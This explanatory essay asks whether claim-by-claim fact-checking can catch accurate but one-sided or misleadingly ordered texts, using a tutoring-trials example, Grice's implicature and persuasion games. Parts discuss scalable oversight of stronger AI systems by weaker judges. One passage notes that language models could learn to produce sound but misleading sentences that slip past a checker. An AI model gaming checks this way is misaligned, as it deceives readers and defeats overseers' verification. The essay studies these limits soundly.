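# Can balance, completeness and fair emphasis be turned into checkable claims?

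## How does claim-by-claim checking work?

Claim-by-claim checking tests whether a long text is accurate. A checker splits the text into short factual statements, looks up evidence for each one and works out what share of them the evidence supports. Most recent research on the method concerns text from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they produce too many long answers to check by hand. The method is designed to catch false statements. Whether it can also catch a text that is accurate but one-sided is harder to say and depends a good deal on how the checking works.

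*Decomposition* means splitting a text or question into smaller parts, judging the parts separately and combining the results. An *atomic claim* is a short, self-contained statement that a checker extracts from a text to check on its own. Decompositions often have several levels, with a broad claim at the top and narrower claims below it. These claims form a tree, and each claim in it is a *node*.

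### From text to score

The standard form of the method goes back to Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, who wanted a finer measure than "this answer is right" or "this answer is wrong". Even single sentences turned out to be too coarse. A ChatGPT sentence in their data held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported information with unsupported. They therefore scored a text by its atomic claims:

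$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of claims in } y \text{ that the source } C \text{ supports}}{\text{number of claims in } y}$$

This share is the text's *factual precision*. A language model's FActScore is its average factual precision over the prompts it answered.

The definition measures whether a chosen source *C* (Wikipedia, in Min and colleagues' tests) supports each claim, not whether the claim is true in general. It assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether *C* supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the contents of *C* neither conflict nor overlap. Biographies fit these assumptions fairly well, but Min and colleagues warn that the score does not apply where the facts are nuanced or debatable, or where sources often contradict each other. Equal weighting is also awkward for judging emphasis, since a politician's date of birth counts as much as the scandal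 that ended her career.

People did the first round of checking. Three systems wrote biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Annotators corrected a machine-made list of the claims in each biography, and a separate group labelled each claim Supported, Not-supported or Irrelevant. The share of claims labelled Supported was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web. The denominator includes irrelevant claims, which annotators didn't check against evidence, but excludes refusals. ChatGPT's results were 50.0% supported, 27.5% unsupported and 8.3% irrelevant, with refusals making up the rest, so its score was 50.0/85.8, or 58.3%. When two annotators labelled the same biographies, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the system.

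At $4 per biography this was too expensive to repeat for every new model, so Min and colleagues automated it. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, who rebuilt the system with openly available models, give a plain account of the steps:

1. Software cuts the text into sentences.
2. A language model, with a few similar worked examples in its prompt, lists the atomic claims in each sentence.
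3. A search component takes the topic and the claim and finds the five most relevant Wikipedia passages.
4. A second language model receives the passages and the claim, followed by the question "True or False?"
5. The program divides the number of "True" answers by the number of claims.

The best automated versions came within two percentage points of the human score, but mistakes about individual claims can cancel out in the total. ChatGPT judged single claims more accurately, but it erred towards labelling them Supported, which tended to inflate the overall score. A smaller model combined with a second test made more mistakes on single claims, but in both directions, and its totals were often closer to the human ones. The percentage can therefore be accurate even when the list of errors is not. It also depends on the set-up. GPT-4's biographies scored 73.1% and 59.9% under two versions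 of the original estimator and 50.1% under Lage and Ostermann's, although all three ranked ten models in almost the same order. Comparing texts that went through the same pipeline seems safer than relying on any single score.

Labelling a claim can also take more than finding a matching passage. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims. In 13 cases, a single Wikipedia sentence contradicted the claim. In seven more, the error was clear only from reading a whole page, often because the page lacked something it would have contained if the claim were true, such as a film among an actress's credits. So checkers already reason from absence when they judge small claims, which they can do because an encyclopedia page is short and reasonably thorough.

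### What makes a good list of claims

If the extraction step distorts the text, the later steps check claims that the text doesn't make. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) proposes three criteria for judging extraction.

*Entailment* requires that the extracted claims be true if the text is true. *Coverage* requires that the claims capture all the verifiable information in the text and leave out the rest. For example, claims extracted from "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" should include the numbers of stars and stripes but omit "iconic". *Decontextualization* requires that each claim include enough context to be understood on its own.

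It is difficult to check whether a claim keeps enough context. Suppose that John Smith defends government regulation in a podcast episode about electric vehicles. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" reads well by itself, but a search may show that he opposes regulation in healthcare, and the checker would then mark an accurate sentence as false. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore write a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, retrieve evidence for each version separately, and see whether the verdicts differ. In *SoK*, a review of 121 works on formal methods in fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) add that decontextualization settles what the words refer to but not the quantifier, the population or the time interval. For example, "Tutoring raises test scores" has no unclear pronoun but doesn't specify which pupils, how many of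 them, or over what period.

Metropolitansky and Larson leave atomicity out of the criteria because splitting has no natural stopping point. The claim that California and New York banned plastic bags can be split into one claim per state, and those can be split further, down to "California exists". Earlier studies also found no consistent benefit from finer splitting. But the number of claims is the denominator of the score, so two extractors that split the same text differently will give it different scores, as Huang (2025) points out in *DecMetrics*.

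*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) shows how splitting a sentence into claims affects its score, using a sentence that puts France's population at 64.5 million, as of 2026 and excluding the overseas departments. If the extractor keeps everything in one claim, a wrong year reduces that claim's score to zero. If it removes the year and the exclusion, the population figure may be impossible to verify. The paper's system stores a core statement with its qualifiers attached and scores each part, so a wrong year would lower the score by one unit out of three. On ChatGPT biographies, its scores correlated with human ones at about 0.9. The two other systems tested did nearly as well on correlation, and the new system's clearer advantage was that its errors were smaller.

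Metropolitansky and Larson also built an extractor, Claimify, to meet their criteria. For each sentence, a language model removes the unverifiable content, sets the sentence aside if readers would probably disagree about its meaning, and then splits what remains into claims. On a set of 396 chatbot answers, 99.0% of Claimify's claims followed from their source, and the claims captured 87.6% of the verifiable elements. The three other extractors captured between 56.1% and 92.2%. About four-fifths of Claimify's claims passed the context test. Metropolitansky and Larson were testing their own system, and a language model did most of the grading, so the ranking deserves some caution. Still, a careful extractor lost about an eighth of the checkable content. Claimify also deliberately removes evaluative wording such as "iconic", so some of a text's emphasis is lost before any checking begins.

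### Why small checks are attractive

A similar idea appears in research on supervising AI systems. *Factored Cognition*, a project of the research organisation Ought, explores whether people can solve hard problems by combining "small and mostly context-free contributions" from individuals who do not know the big picture. It starts from a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a question but can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, each of whom also has 15 minutes and can delegate in turn. How much ordinary thinking can be divided up this way remains an open question.

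Claim-by-claim checking is attractive partly because less capable or less informed judges can do it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes scalable oversight as the problem of a weaker overseer supervising a stronger system; in everyday use, the overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. That person may be unable to assess a forty-page report on kidney disease, but could well tell whether a quoted passage supports a particular sentence. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to novels. Their model summarised short sections, then summarised the summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People could rate a summary at any stage without having read the novel. Collecting the same data from people who had read the entire book would have cost more than 50 times as much per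 data point.

Errors also become easier to locate. Someone who doubts a fact in one of those book summaries can follow it down the tree to the original passage. Ought (2020) used a similar structure for arguments about film reviews. An expert who had read the review made a claim about it and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. Other people then judged single steps without seeing the rest. A claim passed only if every step in its tree passed, a rule Ought calls "weakest-link", so a failed claim could be traced to the step that failed. Ought hoped that untrained judges could eventually spot-check experts in fields they know nothing about, but the experiments gave mixed results.

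Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) used the same property in *Iterated Decomposition* to repair language-model programs that work in visible steps. They found the failing step, refined it and ran the program again. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% at describing the placebo in a clinical trial, and from 53% to 70% at judging whether participants had kept to a treatment. Some of the repairs gave a step more context, so the gains cannot all be attributed to small steps.

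According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), however, decomposition helps as long as people can judge each subtask correctly more easily than they can judge the whole task. Checking a date against an encyclopedia clearly meets this condition, but deciding how relevant an experiment is to a broader conclusion may not, because experts can disagree about relevance even when the question looks small. The book summaries also often left out important details or missed the broader context, even though people had rated the work piece by piece.

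### Two meanings of completeness

The literature uses "completeness" and "coverage" for two different relations. Huang calls a list of claims complete if together the claims capture everything necessary in the original text. To train a model to measure this, Huang removed claims from full lists and used the shortened lists as examples of incompleteness. This test is possible because the claims can be compared with the original text. Metropolitansky and Larson also use "coverage" for a relation between the text and the claims.

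Min and colleagues, by contrast, use "coverage" to mean factual recall, the share of the facts a text should contain that it does contain. Their example is a short biography of Mary I of England. It mentions that she was Henry VIII's daughter, that she lost her place in the line of succession, and that she reigned from 1553, but not how she returned to the succession and became queen. Even if an extractor captured every word of that biography, the explanation would still be missing. Balance and fair emphasis depend on how a text compares with the facts it should contain, which factual precision does not measure. A writer can even raise a text's precision by saying less, and Liu and colleagues note that shorter answers may get inflated scores because they make fewer claims.

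Suppose ten equally large and sound trials tested a tutoring programme. Three found that pupils made gains, and seven found no gains. A text then reports the three accurately and doesn't mention the other seven.

The extractor produces one claim for each of the three trials, with the details needed to identify the trial. The claims follow from the text, cover everything in it and make sense on their own. The search returns the three trial reports, and the judge marks each claim Supported, so precision is 3/3, or 100%. A text that accurately reported all ten trials would also score 100% (10/10), so the score cannot distinguish the slanted text from the full one. A judge who sees only one trial would also have no reason to object.

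One proposed remedy keeps the procedure but adds to the list of claims. To the three nodes about the trials, the checker adds a fourth, "no major counterevidence is omitted". This is a *global claim*, meaning a claim about a text as a whole. No sentence in the text states it, so an extractor would not find it and someone has to add it. The new node is false because seven trials are missing.

How much that matters depends on how the checker combines the results. Under simple averaging, the tutoring text drops from 3/3 to 3/4, but a longer text with a hundred accurate claims and the same fault would score 100/101 (about 99%). Under the weakest-link rule, either text fails if the judge of the fourth node can tell that it is false.

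## Why can a text of true claims still be unfair?

The text about the tutoring programme describes three trials correctly and leaves out seven, yet someone checking its claims one at a time would find no errors. It can still be unfair for two reasons. First, whether a list of claims is true depends only on whether each claim is true, but how well the list supports a conclusion also depends on facts that are not on it. Second, readers infer things that a text does not state, including what its writer would have mentioned.

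### Truth and support

"A and B" is true exactly when A is true and B is true, so verifying each claim verifies the whole list, and adding another true claim cannot make the list false. Factual precision relies on this. A checker can give each claim to a different person, who needn't know about the other claims, and then count the verdicts.

Evidence works differently, because learning another true fact can weaken the support it gives. In *On Inductive Logic*, Carnap wrote *c*(*h*, *e*) for the degree to which evidence *e* confirms a hypothesis *h*. A wet street supports the hypothesis that it has rained, but much less so once you learn that a street-cleaning lorry has just gone past, even though the street is still wet.

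Carnap's degree of confirmation, *c*(*h*, *e*), relates a hypothesis *h* to a sentence of evidence *e*, so anyone can calculate it for any *e*, including one picked to make *h* look good. To address this, Carnap proposed the *requirement of total evidence*, under which a person who uses a degree of confirmation to decide which bets are fair must take *e* to be all the relevant evidence available at the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he regarded this requirement as part of the methodology of induction. It is a rule about how to use the calculation, and no step inside the calculation tests whether *e* is complete. Similarly, checking a text claim by claim doesn't test whether the text leaves out relevant evidence.

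The tutoring example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a reader starts out thinking the programme is as likely to work as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that the trials are independent, and that each has a 0.8 chance of reporting a gain if the programme works and a 0.2 chance if it doesn't. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{works} \mid e)}{P(\text{does not work} \mid e)} = \frac{P(\text{works})}{P(\text{does not work})} \times \frac{P(e \mid \text{works})}{P(e \mid \text{does not work})}$$

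Each reported gain multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, which is 4. Each trial without a gain multiplies them by 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. Three gains taken at face value therefore give odds of 4³, or 64 to 1 in favour. Including the seven trials without a gain changes the odds to 4³/4⁷, or 1 to 256.

| Trials the reader takes into account | Odds that the programme works | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 gains | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
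| 3 gains, 1 without a gain | 16 to 1 | 94.1% |
| 3 gains, 3 without | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 gains, 4 without | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 3 gains, 7 without | 1 to 256 | 0.4% |

A text that reported one of the seven unfavourable trials would seem more balanced, but its readers would still be about 94% confident that the programme works, when it almost certainly doesn't.

A separate judge could assess each trial and supply a factor of 4 or 1/4, and a program could multiply the factors. But a judge who sees only one trial cannot tell that the list includes three trials when it should include ten. And if the trials are not independent, the factor for each one depends on the others. Three reports about the same pupils taking the same test could all be accurate in every detail, but together they would carry roughly the weight of one trial, so the odds would be near 4 to 1 instead of 64 to 1.

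It is unclear whether anyone can meet Carnap's requirement. Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, was suspicious of it. People constantly estimate probabilities, for instance when forecasting the weather, without explicitly listing their evidence. Climbing stairs and catching a ball also seem to involve such estimates, and nobody makes those from a list of everything they know.

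A checker may not be able to compare a text with the total evidence, because a full list of that evidence may not exist. But a fair text only needs to include enough evidence that adding the rest would not change the conclusion much. For example, a text that reported two of the gains and five of the other trials would omit three of the ten trials. Its readers would arrive at odds of 1 to 64, which is inaccurate, but they would be right to doubt the programme.

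Judging whether a text is one-sided also requires deciding which body of evidence to compare it with. The encyclopedia refers to the evidence available to a scientist "or her scientific community", and these can differ a good deal. A writer who has never heard of the seven trials produces the same misleading text as a writer who deliberately left them out, so finding that the text is one-sided doesn't establish whether the writer was honest.

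### True events in a false order

Writers can also mislead by the way they arrange true claims. MontageLie, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether automatic checkers can detect this. Its narratives combine true statements about events but put the events in a different order, so that the story suggests something false.

Suppose a school's scores rose in March and the school began its tutoring programme the following September. A text says, "The school introduced tutoring. Scores rose." Both sentences are true, but most readers will conclude that the tutoring came first, and many will conclude that it caused the rise. An extractor turns the text into two separate claims, one about the programme and one about the scores, which removes the misleading order before anyone checks the claims.

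The benchmark measures each checker by AUC, the chance (as a percentage) that it scores a randomly chosen honest text above a randomly chosen misleading one. A perfect checker gets 100 and random guessing gets 50. FActScore got 50.45. The same small language model got 64.23 when it judged whole texts, so splitting the text seems to have removed nearly all of the model's modest ability to tell honest texts from misleading ones.

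Stronger models may well have improved on the 64.23 since then, but they would not help FActScore much. As long as the extracted claims leave out the order of events, an ideal judge would mark every claim in both versions as supported. Honest and misleading texts would all get the same score, so the AUC would be exactly 50. Images can create a similar problem. *VisualMontage* (2026) describes simulations in which AI agents that read both images and text confidently accepted false conclusions from authentic images with locally accurate captions.

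Judging a text as a whole is not always better than splitting it up. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) argues that when a judge assesses a response as a single unit, the correct material around an isolated error can hide the error. Splitting the response makes that error easier to find, but it discards what a MontageLie text gets wrong.

DoveScore, a fix proposed alongside the benchmark, checks the facts and then checks whether the text puts the events in the same order as the source. For the school, this amounts to adding the claim "the school introduced tutoring before scores rose", which a judge needs only two dates to see is false. DoveScore did better than the existing claim-by-claim methods, which suggests that a known relation between claims can become a node of its own. Checking the order needn't take many comparisons. Twenty events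 form 190 pairs, but if a text tells them as a single sequence, checking the 19 neighbouring pairs is enough, because if each event comes before the next, the whole sequence is in order.

The same approach can work for other relations, as long as someone names them in advance. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) prompts a language model to list the relationships in a sentence, including cause, time order, comparison and who said what, before splitting it. *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) proposes rules that use relations between events in the claim and the evidence, and it distinguishes "causes" from "intends to cause". That distinction matters for a text about tutoring, because a programme that a school introduces to raise scores may not raise them.

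But these checks only connect events already supplied to the checker. The slanted text about the three trials could give them in the right order, attribute them correctly and claim no false causes, and DoveScore would detect no errors. The seven missing trials are connected to the text only by bearing on the same question, and a checker has to find them before it can add a node for them. Some systems even avoid the kind of claim that would help. The prompt in *CAAFC* (2026), for example, asks for sub-claims that a checker can verify without aggregating facts, but verifying "most trials found gains" requires aggregating them.

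### What a text implies by leaving something out

The odds show that the omitted trials matter to the conclusion, but they don't explain why a reader would assume that no trials were omitted. A text that mentions three trials does not state that there are only three. Grice (1975) gave one influential explanation in *Logic and Conversation* by separating what a speaker says from what the speaker implies.

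In Grice's opening example, somebody asks how a friend is getting on in his job at a bank. The answer is that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The last part literally means only that he has not been to prison, but the listener will infer more, perhaps that the friend is the sort of person a bank job would tempt. Grice called this an *implicature*, meaning something that a reader or listener may fairly infer from what somebody said, although the speaker didn't state it.

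Grice traced many implicatures to a general expectation, the Cooperative Principle, that people will contribute what the purpose of their exchange requires at that point. He grouped the more specific expectations, or *maxims*, under four heads. Quality covers truth and having adequate evidence, and manner covers clarity, brevity and order. Omissions mostly involve the other two, relation and quantity. The maxim of relation is to be relevant. The maxims of quantity are to be "as informative as is required (for the current purposes of the exchange)", and no more informative than that. Grice compared quantity to helping someone mend a car, where a person who needs four screws expects the helper to hand over four, "rather than two or six".

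Suppose a reader wants to know whether the tutoring programme works, and finds a text that appears to answer the question by describing three successful trials but leaves out seven unsuccessful ones. The reader has no reason to think that the writer is being uncooperative, and a writer who was as informative as the question requires would have mentioned unsuccessful trials. So the reader concludes that there are none, or that they are too weak or too small to matter. Few readers will spell this reasoning out, but it is reasonable, and here it leads to a false belief. Grice noted that someone who quietly breaks a maxim will in some cases be "liable to mislead", as the writer is here.

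The same expectations help explain how emphasis can mislead. Grice was not sure that he needed the rule against giving too much information, but one reason for it was that hearers may think the excess has some particular point. If a report on the ten trials devotes a page to a minor flaw in one of the seven and a line to each of the others, readers are likely to assume that the flaw is important, even though no sentence in the report states that it is.

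On this view, the text already implies something close to the global claim "no major counterevidence is omitted." The checker who adds that claim as a fourth node is only writing down what an ordinary reader would take the text to mean. That would answer the complaint that the checker holds the writer to a standard the writer never accepted.

### Can a checker write down what readers infer?

Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) similarly argue, in *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, that a single statement can mislead even if it is *sound*, meaning that it follows validly from true premises. They discuss fact-checking systems that translate a claim into logical formulas and accept it if it is sound.

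Suppose we know only that tariffs for France will go up 10%. It follows logically that tariffs will go up 10% for either France or some other European countries, because "A or B" is true whenever A is true. But readers would infer that other countries might face the increase, which the premise doesn't support. It also follows that the increase for France is "possible", but readers would infer that it might not happen. And in standard logic it follows that tariffs for France will go up if interest rates do not decrease, but readers tend to think this means a decrease would prevent the rise.

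These sentences are rather artificial, but Chan and colleagues say they worry mainly about a system that approves such a sentence when given one, rather than one that produces it unprompted. Statements with "or" are common enough in news reports and official announcements. Another of their examples, closer to MontageLie, is "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her", which suggests that the fight came first and often that it contributed to the decision. If John decided before the fight, the sentence is literally compatible with the facts but misleading.

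Their proposed remedy is *claim expansion*. A language model lists several inferences that people are likely to draw from a claim, including illogical ones, and the system checks each against the verified facts. The original claim's score is based on the share of inferences that pass. This turns the implied content into small claims that can be checked like any others.

Chan and colleagues argue that requiring both soundness and a second test would reject too much, because many acceptable inferences are not logically sound. For example, people who hear that the Federal Reserve may raise interest rates by 0.5% reasonably conclude that it may not, although this does not follow in formal logic. Rejecting only what fails both tests would let the misleading tariff sentences through, because they are sound.

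Language models could learn to write sound but misleading sentences if those are the ones that get past the filter, even if people who spread misinformation don't use "or" and "if" because blunt assertions persuade better. Chan and colleagues don't think it is enough to show users the logical derivation and let them decide. Many users would be unable to review it, especially at scale, and those who asked a language model to review it would again be relying on a model's estimate of what people infer.

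The objection that a second test rejects too much seems weaker for omissions. The fourth node in the tutoring example is itself a second test, but a claim about a trial passes if the trial report supports it. That test doesn't reject ordinary reasonable statements the way formal logic does.

Claim expansion is harder to assess because Chan and colleagues propose it without testing it. They accept that a model may generate irrelevant or socially biased inferences, and suggest giving less weight to inferences in which the model has low confidence. Another weakness is that the score is an average, so a claim with nine harmless inferences and one seriously false one would score 90%.

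In the tutoring text, a single sentence such as "this trial found a gain" leads people to infer little about other trials. But when three such sentences are the whole answer to whether the programme works, people infer that the evidence is favourable. A model that expanded each claim separately would probably miss that inference, so it would have to read the claims together. Research on half-truths, accurate statements that mislead by leaving out something relevant, faces a similar problem.

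### When does silence imply anything?

Grice's own account limits how far a checker can rely on what a text implies. Under his maxim of quantity, speakers should give the information that the current purpose requires, and purposes vary. A page titled "Three trials that found gains from tutoring" only has to describe three such trials, and nobody expects a barrister's closing speech to put the other side's case. Grice also allowed that the purpose of an exchange may be indefinite enough to leave people considerable latitude, and a long report with many kinds of readers may have no single purpose. He considered grounding the maxims in something like a contract between speakers, but found that this did not fit quarrels or letter writing comfortably.

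It is easier to tell what a text should include when it answers a direct question. If somebody asks a chatbot whether the tutoring programme works, the question sets the purpose and creates about as strong an expectation as there can be that the answer will mention seven unsuccessful trials. The checker still has to decide which facts are relevant enough to expect. Grice's maxim of relation is just "Be relevant", but he admitted that it concealed questions he found exceedingly difficult, about what kinds of relevance there are and how they shift during a conversation. The word "major" in the global claim raises much the same questions.

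The maxims can also conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes a speaker who must choose between saying less than the listener wants and saying something without sufficient evidence. A writer who has heard of an eleventh trial only through a rumour faces that choice, and might reasonably leave the trial out. Brevity can also be a reason to omit something. These excuses are weak in the tutoring text, because "Seven other trials found no gains" takes only six words. They are much stronger in a field with hundreds of studies, where any short text must leave most of them out. A reader of such a text can infer at most that the studies it includes matter more than those it omits.

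Under Grice's definition, a speaker conversationally implies something only if listeners may presume that the speaker is following the maxims, or at least the Cooperative Principle. A speaker can openly opt out, for example by saying "my lips are sealed". A text that begins with "This page lists positive results only" does something similar, so its readers have no reason to conclude that other results don't exist. But the claim that the page omits no major counterevidence is still false.

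The tutoring text implies the global claim if it is presented as a full answer to the question, but not if it is presented as an advertisement or a partial list. Someone therefore has to decide what kind of text it is before a checker can justify the extra node by what the text implies, and no atomic claim settles that.

### What a sceptical reader infers from silence

Some readers don't assume that the writer is cooperating with them at all. Economists study this situation as a *persuasion game*, in which someone with a stake in a decision tries to influence the person making it, and can withhold evidence but not fake it. A writer whose every claim will be reliably fact-checked is in a similar position, able to mislead by leaving things out but not by lying.

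Paul Milgrom analysed a game of this kind in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Suppose sellers have products with qualities from 1 to 10, all equally common, and each seller can either prove the quality or stay silent. If everyone stayed silent, a buyer would expect the average, 5.5. Sellers with a 6 or more would then gain by proving it. That leaves 1 to 5 among the silent sellers, with an average of 3, so those with a 4 or a 5 speak up too. The average falls to 2, so the seller with a 3 speaks up, and then the seller with a 2. Only the seller with a 1 has nothing to gain by speaking, and a buyer who understands this will assume that any silent seller has a 1.

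The same reasoning protects a sceptical reader of the tutoring text, provided the reader knows that ten trials exist and that the writer wants the programme to look good. Such a writer would have reported a fourth successful trial, so the reader assumes that the other seven found no gains. This reader arrives at odds of 1 to 256, while a trusting reader arrives at 64 to 1.

This scepticism requires the reader to know what the writer could have disclosed and which conclusion the writer favours. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and John Roberts also considered decision-makers who are less sophisticated or less well informed, and showed that competition between parties with opposed interests can, under some conditions, make up for these shortcomings. The publisher of a rival programme, for instance, would want to mention the seven trials.

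Without a rival, the writer's silence is much harder to interpret when the reader doesn't know how many trials exist. Suppose the reader thinks three trials and ten are equally likely, and expects the writer to report every gain and hide everything else. If the programme works, the chance of a report of exactly three gains is 0.512 with three trials and about 0.001 with ten, which averages to 0.256. If it doesn't work, the chances are 0.008 and 0.201, which average to 0.105. The odds are therefore about 2.4 to 1 in favour of the programme working.

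That figure is wrong whether the writer is selective or honest. If ten trials exist, the odds should be 1 to 256, and the selective writer has gained from the reader's uncertainty. If only three exist and all found gains, the odds should be 64 to 1, and the honest writer has lost most of the credit the evidence deserves. The honest writer cannot fix this by producing another trial report, because the reader needs to know that there are no more to produce. With a reliable check of "no major counterevidence is omitted", the reader could tell which kind of writer they were reading.

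## What would "no major counterevidence is omitted" assert?

The fourth node has a different logical form from the three nodes about trials. "This trial found a gain" describes one trial, while the global claim denies that something exists. It says that there is no item in the domain that counts against the text's conclusion, is major, and is absent from the text. The *domain*, *D*, is the body of facts or evidence over which the claim ranges. In symbols:

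$$\neg\exists x\,\big(x \in D \wedge \text{CountsAgainst}(x) \wedge \text{Major}(x) \wedge \text{Absent}(x)\big)$$

"No major counterevidence is omitted" means that every major item in the domain that counts against the conclusion appears in the text. Nobody can judge the claim until its four terms are defined, and the tutoring text can pass or fail depending on the definitions.

### Settling the four terms

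Suppose journals published only the three trials that found gains, a public register lists four of the others, and the last three are in a funder's files. If the domain is the journal literature, the text omits nothing and the global claim is true. If the domain includes the register, the claim is false, because the text omits four trials that would have cut the reader's probability that the programme works from 98.5% to 20%.

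Something similar happened with antidepressants. Ioannidis (2008), in *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, describes an analysis of the trials submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for the approval of 12 drugs. Only half of the trials had statistically significant results, but almost all the published reports presented their results as significant. If a summary covered every published report, the claim that it omits no major counterevidence could be true of the journals but badly wrong for the FDA's files.

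A domain also needs a rule about what belongs in it. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) discusses this problem for large databases of facts such as Wikidata, and defines completeness by comparison with an ideal database that contains every true statement about the domain. That works for the member states of the United Nations but not for Albert Einstein's hobbies. He played the violin, but it is unclear whether going for walks or eating chocolate should count. "Evidence about tutoring" is more like the hobbies, while "trials of this programme" is more like the list of states, although someone must still decide whether to include a pilot study of eight pupils.

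An item *counts against* a conclusion if it is less likely when the conclusion is true than when it is false. In the earlier odds calculation, a trial without a gain counted against "the programme works". It would hardly count against "the programme has worked in some schools", so a text that drew only that conclusion could leave out all seven trials and still pass. How strongly an item counts against a conclusion also depends on other facts. If hardly any pupils in the seven trials attended the sessions, those trials would probably have found no gain even if the tutoring works, so they would hardly count against "the programme works".

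Evidence can also count against a conclusion by weakening the evidence for it. Suppose a correction shows that one of the three reported gains came from a data-entry error. The correction removes a factor of 4, lowering the odds from 64:1 to 16:1, even though it isn't evidence that tutoring fails. Adding a trial without a gain would have the same effect on the odds.

The claim needs a threshold for *major*. If an item is major when it lowers the reader's probability by at least one percentage point, each of the seven trials is major, because adding any one of them lowers the probability from 98.5% to 94.1%. If an item is major only when it reverses the conclusion, none of the trials is. Without a stated threshold, judges are likely to use different ones. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), language models graded the importance of details from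 medical consultations, and two of them agreed barely more often than chance until the researchers wrote a grading guide.

It can also be hard to tell whether something is absent. The tutoring text might say that "results elsewhere have been mixed", or list the seven trials in its bibliography without describing them. Fox and colleagues treated absence as a matter of degree. They deleted facts from clinical notes and distinguished complete removals from those that left a fragment, or a second full statement, elsewhere in the note. Complete removal was surprisingly difficult. A panel of models accepted only 71 of 126 attempts, and most of the others failed because the fact survived somewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

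*AbsenceBench* (2025) avoids this difficulty by deleting pieces of poems, number sequences and code changes, where each piece is either present or absent, but it does not cover missing evidence. A text can mention a trial and still omit its result. Ioannidis reports that some negative antidepressant trials were published in a form that made them look positive. A text that cited those publications would mention the trials but omit the counterevidence, so the global claim should require the result itself to appear.

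### Why is the claim easier to refute than to confirm?

The philosopher Karl Popper stressed that no set of observations can verify a universal law, but a single genuine counter-instance refutes it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains. The claim that no major counterevidence is omitted has the same asymmetry. One omitted major trial shows that the claim is false, but someone who searches one journal and finds nothing has learned only about that journal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* likewise notes that failing to see a unicorn in a particular place doesn't show that there are none elsewhere.

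Most of the atomic claims in the tutoring example are easier to settle. A checker can confirm or refute "this trial found a gain" by reading one trial report, however many other trials exist. But an extractor might also take "no trial lasted longer than a year" from a text. That claim is short, but it is as hard to confirm as the global claim because the difficulty comes from its form.

The claim can be confirmed if it covers a finite domain. Popper distinguished strictly universal statements from numerically universal ones, which cover a limited number of things. *Popper on Strict and Numerical Universality* (2015) notes that the two kinds look the same in standard logic, but that numerically universal statements are strictly speaking singular, like statements about particular things. If the domain is a register of ten trials and the text mentions three, a checker can examine the other seven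 to see whether any is major counterevidence. The result applies only to the register, and extending it to all trials requires knowing that the register is complete, which is another universal claim.

Database researchers frame the choice as one between two assumptions. Under the *closed-world assumption*, anything a database doesn't contain is false, so if a register lists only ten trials, there is no eleventh. Under the *open-world assumption*, anything missing from the database is unknown. Razniewski and colleagues point out that the open-world assumption makes it impossible to answer "no" to any query. A checker who asks whether the text has omitted a trial could then answer only "yes" or "unknown", so they could never mark the global claim as true.

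Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, show that even an excellent judge has this problem. They studied answer keys, the lists of acceptable answers that language models write for grading other systems. A reviewer who could always find out whether a given answer belongs on the list could catch wrong entries by checking each one, but would have to think of a missing answer before checking whether it belongs.

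Suppose a reviewer knows of ten tutoring trials. Those may be the only ones, or there may be an eleventh that the reviewer has never heard of. Questions about the ten would get the same answers either way, so the reviewer can't use them to tell whether an eleventh exists. To rule it out, the reviewer would have to ask about every possible trial or have independent assurance that the list is complete. Chen and colleagues note that this prevents a reviewer from certifying that nothing is missing, but not from noticing a particular omission.

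An editor who has a reliable source saying that 218 people have won the Nobel Prize in Physics can tell that a database with fewer names is incomplete, even without knowing who is missing. Similarly, if a funder announces that it paid for ten trials of the programme, a checker knows that the tutoring text left out seven. But those seven might all have found gains, so the count alone cannot refute the claim that no major counterevidence is omitted.

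Chen and colleagues also tested how well language models review lists in practice. They took lists of words that share a meaning and either added two wrong words or removed two correct ones. Two models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong words but recovered only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. A larger model recovered 37.5%, but it also added an average of more than five unsupported words to each list that had nothing missing.

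In a second test, the reviewer, GPT-5.1, received a simple rule and all 15 candidate words, so it didn't have to think of any words itself. It caught 94% of the planted wrong words and 64% of the missing ones. But it also removed words from 64% of the correct lists and added words to 54% of them. Subtracting these false alarms leaves 30 percentage points for wrong words and 9 for missing ones, and the 9 was not reliably different from zero.

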